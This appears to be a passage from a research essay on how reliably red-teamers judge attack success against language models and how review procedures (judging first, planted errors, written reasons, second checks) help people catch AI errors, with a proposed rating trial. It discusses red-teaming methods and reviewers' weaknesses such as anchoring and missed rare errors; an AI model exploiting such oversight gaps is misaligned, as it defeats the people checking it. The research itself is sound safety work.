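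The choice of measure also affected the conclusions about the models. The workers' own ratings showed no clear relationship between a model's size and how hard it was to attack. An automated harmfulness score showed that models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they got larger. But the training had rewarded those models for doing well on that same score, so neither measure establishes whether larger models are harder to attack.

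A contest at the DEF CON hacker convention in 2023 comes closer to showing how often people wrongly believe they have succeeded. According to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, contestants had 50 minutes to attempt tasks of their choice from a board of 21, and seven judges scored their submissions. *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* lists 6,384 submissions, of which the judges accepted 2,702, or 42%. (It gives the rate as 45%, perhaps because the organisers left some submissions out of the total.) If people submitted only what they believed had worked, they were wrong more than half the time. But the contest had a prize, so contestants had reason to submit doubtful attempts too if rejections carried no penalty.

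A rating of the whole session is even harder to check. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people made 82 red-teaming attempts, of which 52 counted as successful, 16 as unsuccessful and 14 as ambiguous. The participants also rated their overall performance, but a single overall rating can't show whether someone judged a particular attempt correctly. Judgments about the ambiguous attempts couldn't be clearly marked right or wrong.

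Automated judges don't remove this problem. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight evaluators from published studies to the same 1,040 responses. For one of the two models, the share of responses counted as successful attacks ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% across evaluators. Which model appeared safer also depended on the evaluator.

The eight evaluators were unanimous on 89% of the responses, but most of those were obvious failures. They split on 39 of the 48 responses that one of the researchers had labelled by hand as successes. Wan and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement to different ideas of success, since some evaluators count any answer that isn't a refusal and others count only answers that could plausibly cause harm. Until someone sets a criterion for success, a red-teamer's confidence that an attack worked can't be right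 or wrong.

### Security theatre and the freedom to explore

Red-teaming can also reassure people who took no part in it. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises by AI companies and at DEF CON, along with 104 research papers. It argues that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safe without making them much safer. Crowdworkers and contestants with 30 to 50 minutes per task tended to pursue harms that were easy to produce, so harder ones may have gone untested. None of the six exercises led a developer to withhold a model, and only half led to public examples of what had gone wrong.

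The fact that no release was blocked is weak evidence that the exercises achieved little, because a developer can fix a fault and then release the model. Companies disclosed few details of their fixes, so outsiders often could not tell whether this had happened. The best reply to the paper's charge is its own finding that, in all six cases, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. An exercise can therefore find real faults and still reassure people too much about the rest of the model's behaviour.

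Later critics question the value of the faults that red-teamers do find. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), exercises end as soon as harmful content appears and rarely check what people could already do with an ordinary web search. A long list of successful attacks may therefore contain little that makes anyone more dangerous. *Organization Matters* (2025), based on interviews with 15 red-teamers, reports that few used research on real users to decide which harms to look for. When asked whom they were trying to protect, they gave vague and inconsistent answers.

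People who defend open-ended exercises argue that a script can only find the faults its writer thought of. Weidinger and colleagues tested part of this argument. They gave 225 red-teamers detailed instructions, such as which rule the model should break and which demographic group the conversation should concern, but let them choose the topic. The researchers then sorted these conversations into 20 themes, along with conversations from Anthropic's 2022 exercise, DEF CON and ordinary users who had flagged a bad answer. The table shows the share of each set that fell into some of these themes.

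| Theme | Flagged by users | Anthropic | DEF CON | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 30% | 1% | Under 1% | 1% |
| Image analysis and software | 13% | Under 1% | Under 1% | 0% |
| Gender and race bias | 2% | 4% | 1% | 25% |
| Help with malicious acts | Under 1% | 21% | 1% | 1% |
| Three most common themes together | 55% | 52% | 43% | 56% |

Weidinger and colleagues conclude that open-ended instructions do not lead to broader coverage. People with open-ended instructions and people with detailed ones both clustered around certain themes, and the three most common themes made up a slightly larger share of conversations in the detailed group. But the detailed instructions produced clusters around the themes the researchers wanted. The comparison used existing datasets, which involved different models and people. It also counted themes instead of faults,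 and a hundred conversations on one theme might reveal a hundred different faults or the same one repeatedly.

The themes in the first two rows of the table are more troubling for both approaches. Together they account for 44% of the conversations that users flagged but less than 1% of those from the three red-teaming exercises. Some of this gap has innocent explanations. For example, the red-teamers with detailed instructions could not upload files, and users may flag an answer that is merely unhelpful. But red-teamers who set out to provoke hate speech or crime would also be unlikely to come across bad advice, such as a wrong dose in a reply to a patient.

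In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) used the same AI model as the attacker throughout and changed only its instructions. The attacker made 22,500 attempts on five models, including a copy of itself. It succeeded 18.3% of the time when the instructions named a broad kind of harm, 16.1% when they named a narrower one and 17.3% when they also gave a specific example. The rise from 16.1% to 17.3% came entirely from psychological harm. In the other two areas, autonomy and physical harm, more specific instructions led to fewer successes.

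These differences are small, and a success rate counts the same fault every time it appears. People might also respond differently from a model. But the experiment shows that whoever writes the instructions influences the result even when no human carries out the attack, so a low success rate may reflect the instructions as much as the safety of the model.

Automation lets red-teamers make more attempts. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts on 30 set challenges and found a success rate of 69.5% for automated approaches and 47.6% for manual ones. Only 5.2% of users chose to automate their attacks, and they may have been more skilled to begin with. Each challenge also had a known goal, which made success easy to score but left out the hardest part of red-teaming, deciding what to look for.

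Comparing rates like these can also mislead. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same thing and measure it validly. For example, if a person and a program each have a 5% chance of success per try, a person who tries once has a 5% success rate, but a program that makes 50 independent tries and counts the best one has a 92% success rate.

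A better measure would count distinct faults, weighted by severity. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer. Its automated search found more high-severity cases than the methods it was compared with, and kept finding new faults after they had stopped. However, the study did not randomly assign people to explore freely or follow a script. A fair comparison would give both groups and an automated system the same model and budget. Reviewers who didn't know the source of each fault would then remove duplicates and rate severity.

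In the interviews for *Organization Matters*, 11 of the 15 red-teamers had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on them. Their distrust may be justified, or they may prefer a method that leaves them in control. These explanations are hard to separate without knowing which faults manual and automated red-teaming each miss.

Letting people explore freely can be worthwhile even if it doesn't help them find more faults. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) recommends public exercises partly to make people aware of how AI systems can fail and to give weight to communities' own concerns. An exercise could do both without uncovering anything new, in which case the number of participants would not be evidence that the system is safe.

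### The missing denominator

A red-teamer can be confident about two different things. One is that a particular output is harmful, which other reviewers can check once they have agreed on a criterion. The other is that she has found most of the serious faults. That second belief matters more for deciding whether to release a system, and to score it, somebody would need to know:

share of faults found = faults found / (faults found + faults nobody found)

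Nobody knows how many faults remain unfound. Ganguli and colleagues call the space of possible harms "unknown and unbounded", and their 39,000 attempts did not cover all of it. Staff who tested the models informally found kinds of attack that were missing from the data, and the crowdworkers had never tested the models' ability to write code. Even when one method stops finding new faults, another may still find more.

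Two teams working independently can provide a rough estimate of the total number of faults. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing some, then counting how many of the next catch are marked. Similarly, if one team finds a faults, another finds b, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is a × b / m. But this assumes that all faults are equally easy to find. For example, a system might have 40 easy faults and 60 hard ones, and each team might find half of the easy faults and 5% of the hard ones. Each team would then find 23 faults, and about ten would appear on both lists. The formula would give a total of 52 instead of 100. If both teams look in the same familiar places, their overlap will make the search seem more complete than it was.

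The same gap in knowledge determines how much reassurance a clean result should provide. A clean result is strong evidence only if the exercise would probably have found a fault that was there. Say a hospital thinks there is a 50% chance that its drafting tool mishandles doses for patients with kidney disease. If the exercise had a 90% chance of revealing the fault, a clean result lowers the probability to 9%. If it had a 20% chance, the probability falls only to 44%. In either case, the hospital would read in the report that the team found no problems with doses. The charge of security theatre is most convincing when an organisation assumes the higher chance with no idea of the real one.

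Having a say could make that misjudgment worse. A doctor who chose every attack may feel she was thorough because she tried everything she could think of, but the faults she didn't think of can't lower her confidence. Someone following a script may see its limits more easily, or may trust it too much because experts wrote it. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to choose their attacks or follow instructions, then ask both groups how likely it is that serious faults remain.

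They could score the answers only if they had planted some of the faults. Planting is already common in rating. In *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024), members of the public searched for harmless-looking requests that made image generators produce unsafe pictures, and five professional raters checked each submission. One in ten of the items each rater saw had a known answer, which the raters matched 92% of the time for images and 82% for the wording of the requests. These figures measure how well the raters judged what they saw, not how many unsafe pictures the public failed to find.

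For red-teamers, the planted items would have to be faults in the system itself. If a hospital's technicians secretly planted ten dosing errors in a tool and a doctor found six, they could compare that 60% with her own estimate of the share she had found. The figure would apply to the faults already in the tool only if those were about as hard to find. The technicians can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of, so the figure would still leave out kinds that nobody has imagined.

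## Review procedures that could raise detection

Planted faults can show how many errors reviewers miss. To help its doctors miss fewer, a hospital can change when a doctor sees the model's answer, what she has to write down and who checks the result. These changes often let her keep the power to edit or reject a draft.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People who see an AI's answer first, even experts, tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the share fell from 82% to 46%. A doctor who commits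 to a verdict before seeing the model's at least has something to compare it with.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated court cases in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three defendants and rated each one's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. Within each case, all the statements pointed to the same verdict. A fictitious AI agreed with the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Half the participants gave their own judgement before seeing the AI's, and the other half saw the AI's first.

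In the third case, 66.2% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's wrong assessment were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen it. The people who judged first then saw the assessment and could confirm or change their answers, after which only 43.2% were right. At the same step, 34.2% of the other group were right, and the difference between these final results could easily be due to chance.

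Most people did notice that something was wrong, since only 25 of the 150 accepted the AI's assessment. Another 67 rejected it without keeping or finding the right answer, and chose "medium" instead. Such a mistake would matter less for a doctor who only has to flag a suspicious dose than for one whose correction goes straight to the patient.

A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had the same result. Judging first again produced better unaided judgements, but committing to a verdict did not preserve that advantage once people had seen the AI's assessments. The AI was wrong in three cases, and 31.3% of those who judged first got all three right, compared with 29.5% of the others.

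Pathology experts also shift their estimates towards an AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), they estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's figure. Their first estimate had a weight of 0.55 in their final one and the AI's figure had a weight of 0.44, so an expert who said 40% and then saw 60% would typically end up about halfway between the two. Experts shifted towards the AI's figure whether it was better or worse than their own, and the shift was larger under time pressure.

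Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, had more success. They analysed answers from 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient richest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after a "cognitive forcing" step, in which they either made a decision they could later revise, clicked a button, or waited 30 seconds.

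| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use the system often (1–5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Found the system complex (1–5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

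The three forcing steps helped people resist the AI's errors but didn't improve their overall score, so people must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. The steps did not differ reliably from each other, so having to wait may help about as much as having to decide first. If so, the benefit comes from the pause rather than from having more of a say.

Satisfaction and accuracy partly moved in opposite directions. People found the system more complex with a forcing step, and that difference was statistically reliable. They also trusted and liked it a little less, but those two differences could be due to chance. More importantly, people who trusted and liked the system more did worse when it was wrong. A hospital that chose an interface by its doctors' ratings might well choose the one that lets more errors through.

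Judging first also takes time. If the doctor has to write her own reply before she sees the draft, the drafting tool saves her no time. It would be quicker for her to note only the dose she expects and then compare it with the draft. The experiments by Agudo and colleagues suggest that someone else should settle any disagreement between the two.

### Planted errors and feedback

A hospital can also insert known errors into the drafts doctors review and tell the doctors how many they caught. Airports do something similar with Threat Image Projection, software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags and then tells screeners whether they spotted them.

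People miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search for tools in simulated baggage images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues traced the extra misses to people needing more evidence before they reported a target, rather than to a reduced ability to distinguish targets from other items. Short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people keep a less strict criterion afterwards, when targets were rare and feedback had stopped.

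If the same holds for text, planted errors would make doctors more willing to flag drafts but no better at telling wrong ones from sound ones. Accepting more false alarms to catch more errors is probably worthwhile for doses, but less so for spelling.

Feedback would also give many reviewers information they lack. For *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) spent three months with eight university tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 students. The tutors disliked not seeing any effect of their comments, which the team used to update the assistant only once. They stayed unsure whether their work mattered even after the researchers redesigned the interface. A reviewer could use her hit rate to see whether she was catching errors, though not whether the system had improved. An overconfident doctor would also see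 that she had caught six of the last ten errors while feeling 92% sure of her verdicts.

But a score based on ten errors is very imprecise. If a doctor catches six of ten, the 95% confidence interval for her true hit rate runs from about 31% to 83%. If she catches 30 of 50, it still runs from about 46% to 72%. A hospital should therefore combine results from several months or several doctors before drawing conclusions.

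The evidence that telling reviewers their hit rates would help them check AI output is indirect, because it comes from searching for shapes in images, which differs from checking a claim against a patient's chart. Planting errors also has risks. Technicians have to stop every planted error that a doctor misses before it reaches a patient, and doctors may resent the test or learn to recognise the planted errors. As with planted faults in red-teaming, the hit rate covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

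### A check by someone else

In the experiment by Trouche and colleagues, people judged arguments more critically when they thought somebody else had written them. So a colleague who did not edit a draft may see an error that the editor no longer notices. How much this helps depends on what happens when the two disagree.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this procedure with more than 41,000 existing judgements from ten datasets on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and fake reviews. They compared the results with those of people who received the AI's advice and made the final decision themselves.

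The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. But it did better only when the AI was right, by 10.4 points. When the AI was wrong, the tree did 11.9 points worse, and 17.2 points worse than people with no AI.

Suppose two people each judge 70% of cases correctly and make their mistakes independently. The tree catches an AI's error only if both are right, because nobody else looks if the first person agrees with the AI. Under a different rule, both people would judge every output and either could block it.

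| Rule | AI errors caught | Sound outputs wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One person judges alone | 70% | 30% |
| A second person breaks ties | 49% | 9% |
| Either person can block the output | 91% | 51% |

The tree therefore works well for avoiding the rejection of sound outputs but poorly for catching errors. The AI was right in 77% of the cases in the ten datasets. Per 100 cases, the tree would accept about eight right answers that advised people would have rejected, and nearly three wrong answers that they would have caught. Advised people do better than the tree if a missed error does more than about three times as much harm as a wrongly rejected answer, as a wrong dose easily would.

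Berger and colleagues' comparison has two further limits. The tree needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, so it used more human work than the method it beat. Because the researchers combined judgements that people had already made, no tie-breaker knew that a case was in dispute. A doctor who knew might look harder or flag more readily.

In breast screening, two people routinely check the same image. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching a correct final decision when a wrong first reading came from an AI instead of a colleague. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% compared with 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold, and the second readers' higher correction rate did not make up for the extra errors.

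The same paper describes a drawback of separate checking. In one trial, replacing the second radiologist with an AI halved the number of independent readings and preserved cancer detection, but 38% more cases needed a further decision. None of these studies compared people who had edited an AI's draft with colleagues who had not, so the benefit of separating the editor from the checker is still an inference from research on essays and arguments.

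### Asking for a reason or a fault

A doctor can click "approve" without checking the dose. Asking her to write down a reason, or to name the line most likely to be wrong, makes it harder to approve without thinking. Written reasons clearly improved detection in the best recent experiment, although there had been cause to worry about asking for them, since Heath and Gonzalez found that people who built a case for their own position became more confident in it.

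For *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) ran a study in a data science course. Each student wrote a short proposal and received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1 for improving it. The researchers had designed four of the suggestions to be flawed. One cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, and another recommended irrelevant data. The main comparison involved 129 students. All of them accepted or rejected each suggestion separately, and some also had to justify every decision in writing.

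Students who gave reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% among those who did not. They also accepted 86% of the sound ones, compared with 81%. If rejecting a suggestion counts as flagging it, d′ rose from about 0.5 to 1.3. Students who gave reasons were therefore much better at telling bad suggestions from good ones, not just more inclined to reject suggestions.

Many of the written reasons were superficial, so some of the benefit may have come from slowing down, as it may have with the 30-second wait. Tao and colleagues note that their experiment isolates the effect of requiring written reasons but doesn't show what causes it. Half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than a doctor would see in practice. A doctor who sees mostly sound suggestions might end up pasting in the same reason every time.

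The results may differ because Heath and Gonzalez's participants defended a position they already held, whereas the students had to decide about somebody else's suggestion and could just as well write down what was wrong with it. This supports asking a doctor for a possible fault instead of a reason to approve. So does earlier evidence that people's confidence matches their accuracy better after they write down a reason against their answer. Tao and colleagues did not compare the two kinds of question.

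The kind of question reviewers are asked also affects how much they overrely on AI. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task and the draft it produced. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not make the work more demanding. Asking what would happen if a key step changed was less effective, and asking both questions was no better than asking about assumptions alone. Yet people considered the question about changing a step more helpful than the one about assumptions, so their opinions were again a poor guide to how well a procedure worked.

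Organisations often make the mistake of requiring extra work from reviewers who reject a system's output and not from those who accept it. Agudo and colleagues describe RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. An official who changes its risk estimate needs a second person to validate the change. Officials disagree with the system only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it classifies as high-risk go on to reoffend. The extra step may not be the reason they so rarely disagree, but it makes agreeing easier. A form that requires reasons only from doctors who reject a draft would also make agreeing easier.

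### A say where the reviewer knows more

These procedures all try to improve a reviewer's checking. A hospital can also limit her editing to matters on which she has information that the model lacks. When the output is a number, a standard result about combining estimates shows why this matters. Let a be the typical size of the AI's errors, h the typical size of the reviewer's, and r the correlation between them. Then:

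best weight for the reviewer = (a² − rah) / (a² + h² − 2rah)

The weight is positive only if r is smaller than a/h. Suppose the AI is typically off by 10 (a) and the reviewer by 15 (h). If their errors are nearly unrelated (r = 0.2), her estimate deserves a weight of 26%, and combining the two reduces the typical error to about 9. If r is above 0.67, giving her estimate any weight makes the result worse. A less accurate reviewer can therefore improve an AI's answer, but only if she errs for different reasons. A doctor who knows that her patient stopped taking a drug last week can add useful information, unlike Sele and Chugunova's students, who had only the information the model had.

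The tool could prompt her to enter what has changed since the last chart entry and redraft the reply from her answer. It could then take the dose from the prescription record and send any change to a pharmacist. She could still stop any reply she thought was wrong. Editing and stopping need different rules because a needless edit can introduce an error, while a needless stop usually just causes delay.

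Reviewers seem to prefer concentrating on certain cases. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's particular weaknesses and checking borderline grades. These are reports of how the work felt, and a reviewer who searches only where she expects errors will miss errors elsewhere. Any rule that limits a reviewer's say in advance has the same weakness, because someone has to predict correctly where she will know more than the system.

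### What the law asks for

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, overseers of high-risk systems must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. The article sets no minimum hit rate. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, it requires, with some exceptions, that two people separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. This is the closest the article comes to prescribing one of these procedures.

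These rules do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July moved the date for most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The new date covers uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, education and credit assessment. The rules will apply to AI in products such as medical devices in 2028, when the Act takes full effect according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline.

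In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveys 41 laws, guidelines and other policies on governments' use of algorithms, and doubts that such rules protect anyone. Green argues that most research shows people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them. Requiring oversight makes matters worse, in Green's view, because it gives "a false sense of security" and lets agencies adopt poor algorithms and blame the officials who failed to correct them.

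This false security differs from a reviewer's overconfidence. An official may know that she has no time to check anything, while the public feels safe because her name is on the form. So Green's criticism could be right even if having a say didn't make any overseer more confident.

Green is more persuasive about untested oversight than about oversight in general. The students who had to give reasons rejected 59% of the flawed suggestions, up from 35%, so a change in procedure can make people considerably better at rejecting them. Green's proposal allows for such improvements. It would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, show evidence that the planned form of oversight works, and get the public's review and approval before going ahead.

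One of the more recent proposals, a template by Gaube and colleagues, describes what such a case might contain. An organisation records what could go wrong, who watches for it, what information they get and when they should step in. The template distinguishes people who check single outputs from those who look for patterns over time and those who enforce the rules. When the researchers applied it to a hiring system, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other.

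A completed template can show that nobody is responsible for checking doses, but not whether the person responsible notices a wrong one. The template has a line for measurable results such as lower error rates, but to fill it in honestly, a hospital needs to test whether that person catches errors. Approval records are not enough. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues argue that someone who must approve every output and does so routinely "supplies no oversight at all".

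### A trial for a rating team

Suppose a company whose tool drafts medical replies employs raters to mark them as safe or unsafe, and wants to know whether letting raters edit the replies would help them detect unsafe ones. It could randomly assign the raters to three groups. The first could edit anything, the second could edit only the greeting, tone and layout, and the third could only read and judge. The second group would have a say in the reply but could not change its medical content.

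Every rater sees the same 100 drafts in a random order. Clinicians have planted an error in 20 of them, such as a wrong dose or a missing warning, and have checked that the other 80 are sound. Before getting any feedback, the rater records whether each original draft contained an error, where it was and how likely her verdict is to be right. The company also records how long she spends on each draft, because if editing helps only by slowing people down, a timer would be cheaper. At the end, raters say how much influence they felt they had and what share of the errors they think they caught.

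The company wants to be able to detect a rise in the hit rate from 60% to 70%. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of judgements of wrong drafts needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353

This formula assumes that all the judgements are independent. But a careful rater will catch many of her 20 errors and a careless one few, so 20 judgements by one person provide less information than one judgement each by 20 people. To allow for this, statisticians multiply n by the design effect:

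design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of errors each rater sees, and ρ is the correlation between two judgements by the same rater. If ρ is 0.1, raters' true hit rates vary around 60% with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. If each rater sees 20 errors, the design effect is 2.9, so each group needs about 1,024 judgements, or 52 raters. The table gives the number of raters per group for other values.

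| Planted errors per rater | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52 | 68 | 99 |
| 20 | 35 | 52 | 85 |
| 40 | 27 | 44 | 78 |

Showing each rater more errors soon stops reducing the number of raters needed. If ρ is 0.1, each group needs at least 36 raters however many errors they see. This minimum depends on ρ, so the company should run a small pilot to estimate it before deciding how many people to recruit. With 52 raters per group and two minutes per draft, the trial needs 156 people and 520 hours of rating in total. To compare all three groups' hit rates with each other, correcting for three comparisons, the company needs 69 raters per group.

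The company also has to compare false alarms. If hits rose from 60% to 70% and false alarms stayed at 10%, d′ would rise from about 1.5 to 1.8, but if false alarms also rose, to 16%, d′ would stay at about 1.5. With 52 raters per group and the same ρ, the trial has about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false alarms from 10% to 16%.

The trial is more sensitive to changes in confidence than to changes in hits. If raters' average confidence has a standard deviation of ten points, the trial can detect a rise of about 5.5 points. The company should therefore compare the groups' overconfidence directly instead of testing confidence and hits separately.

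Few hospitals can spare 156 doctors. A smaller study could have each doctor work under all three conditions in a random order, with 20 different planted errors in each. Differences between doctors would then largely cancel out, so about 16 doctors could be enough if editing affects them all equally, or about 24 if its effect varies between doctors with a standard deviation of ten points. But one condition can affect the next. A doctor who has been free to correct doses will notice when she can change only the greeting, and may no longer feel that she has a say.
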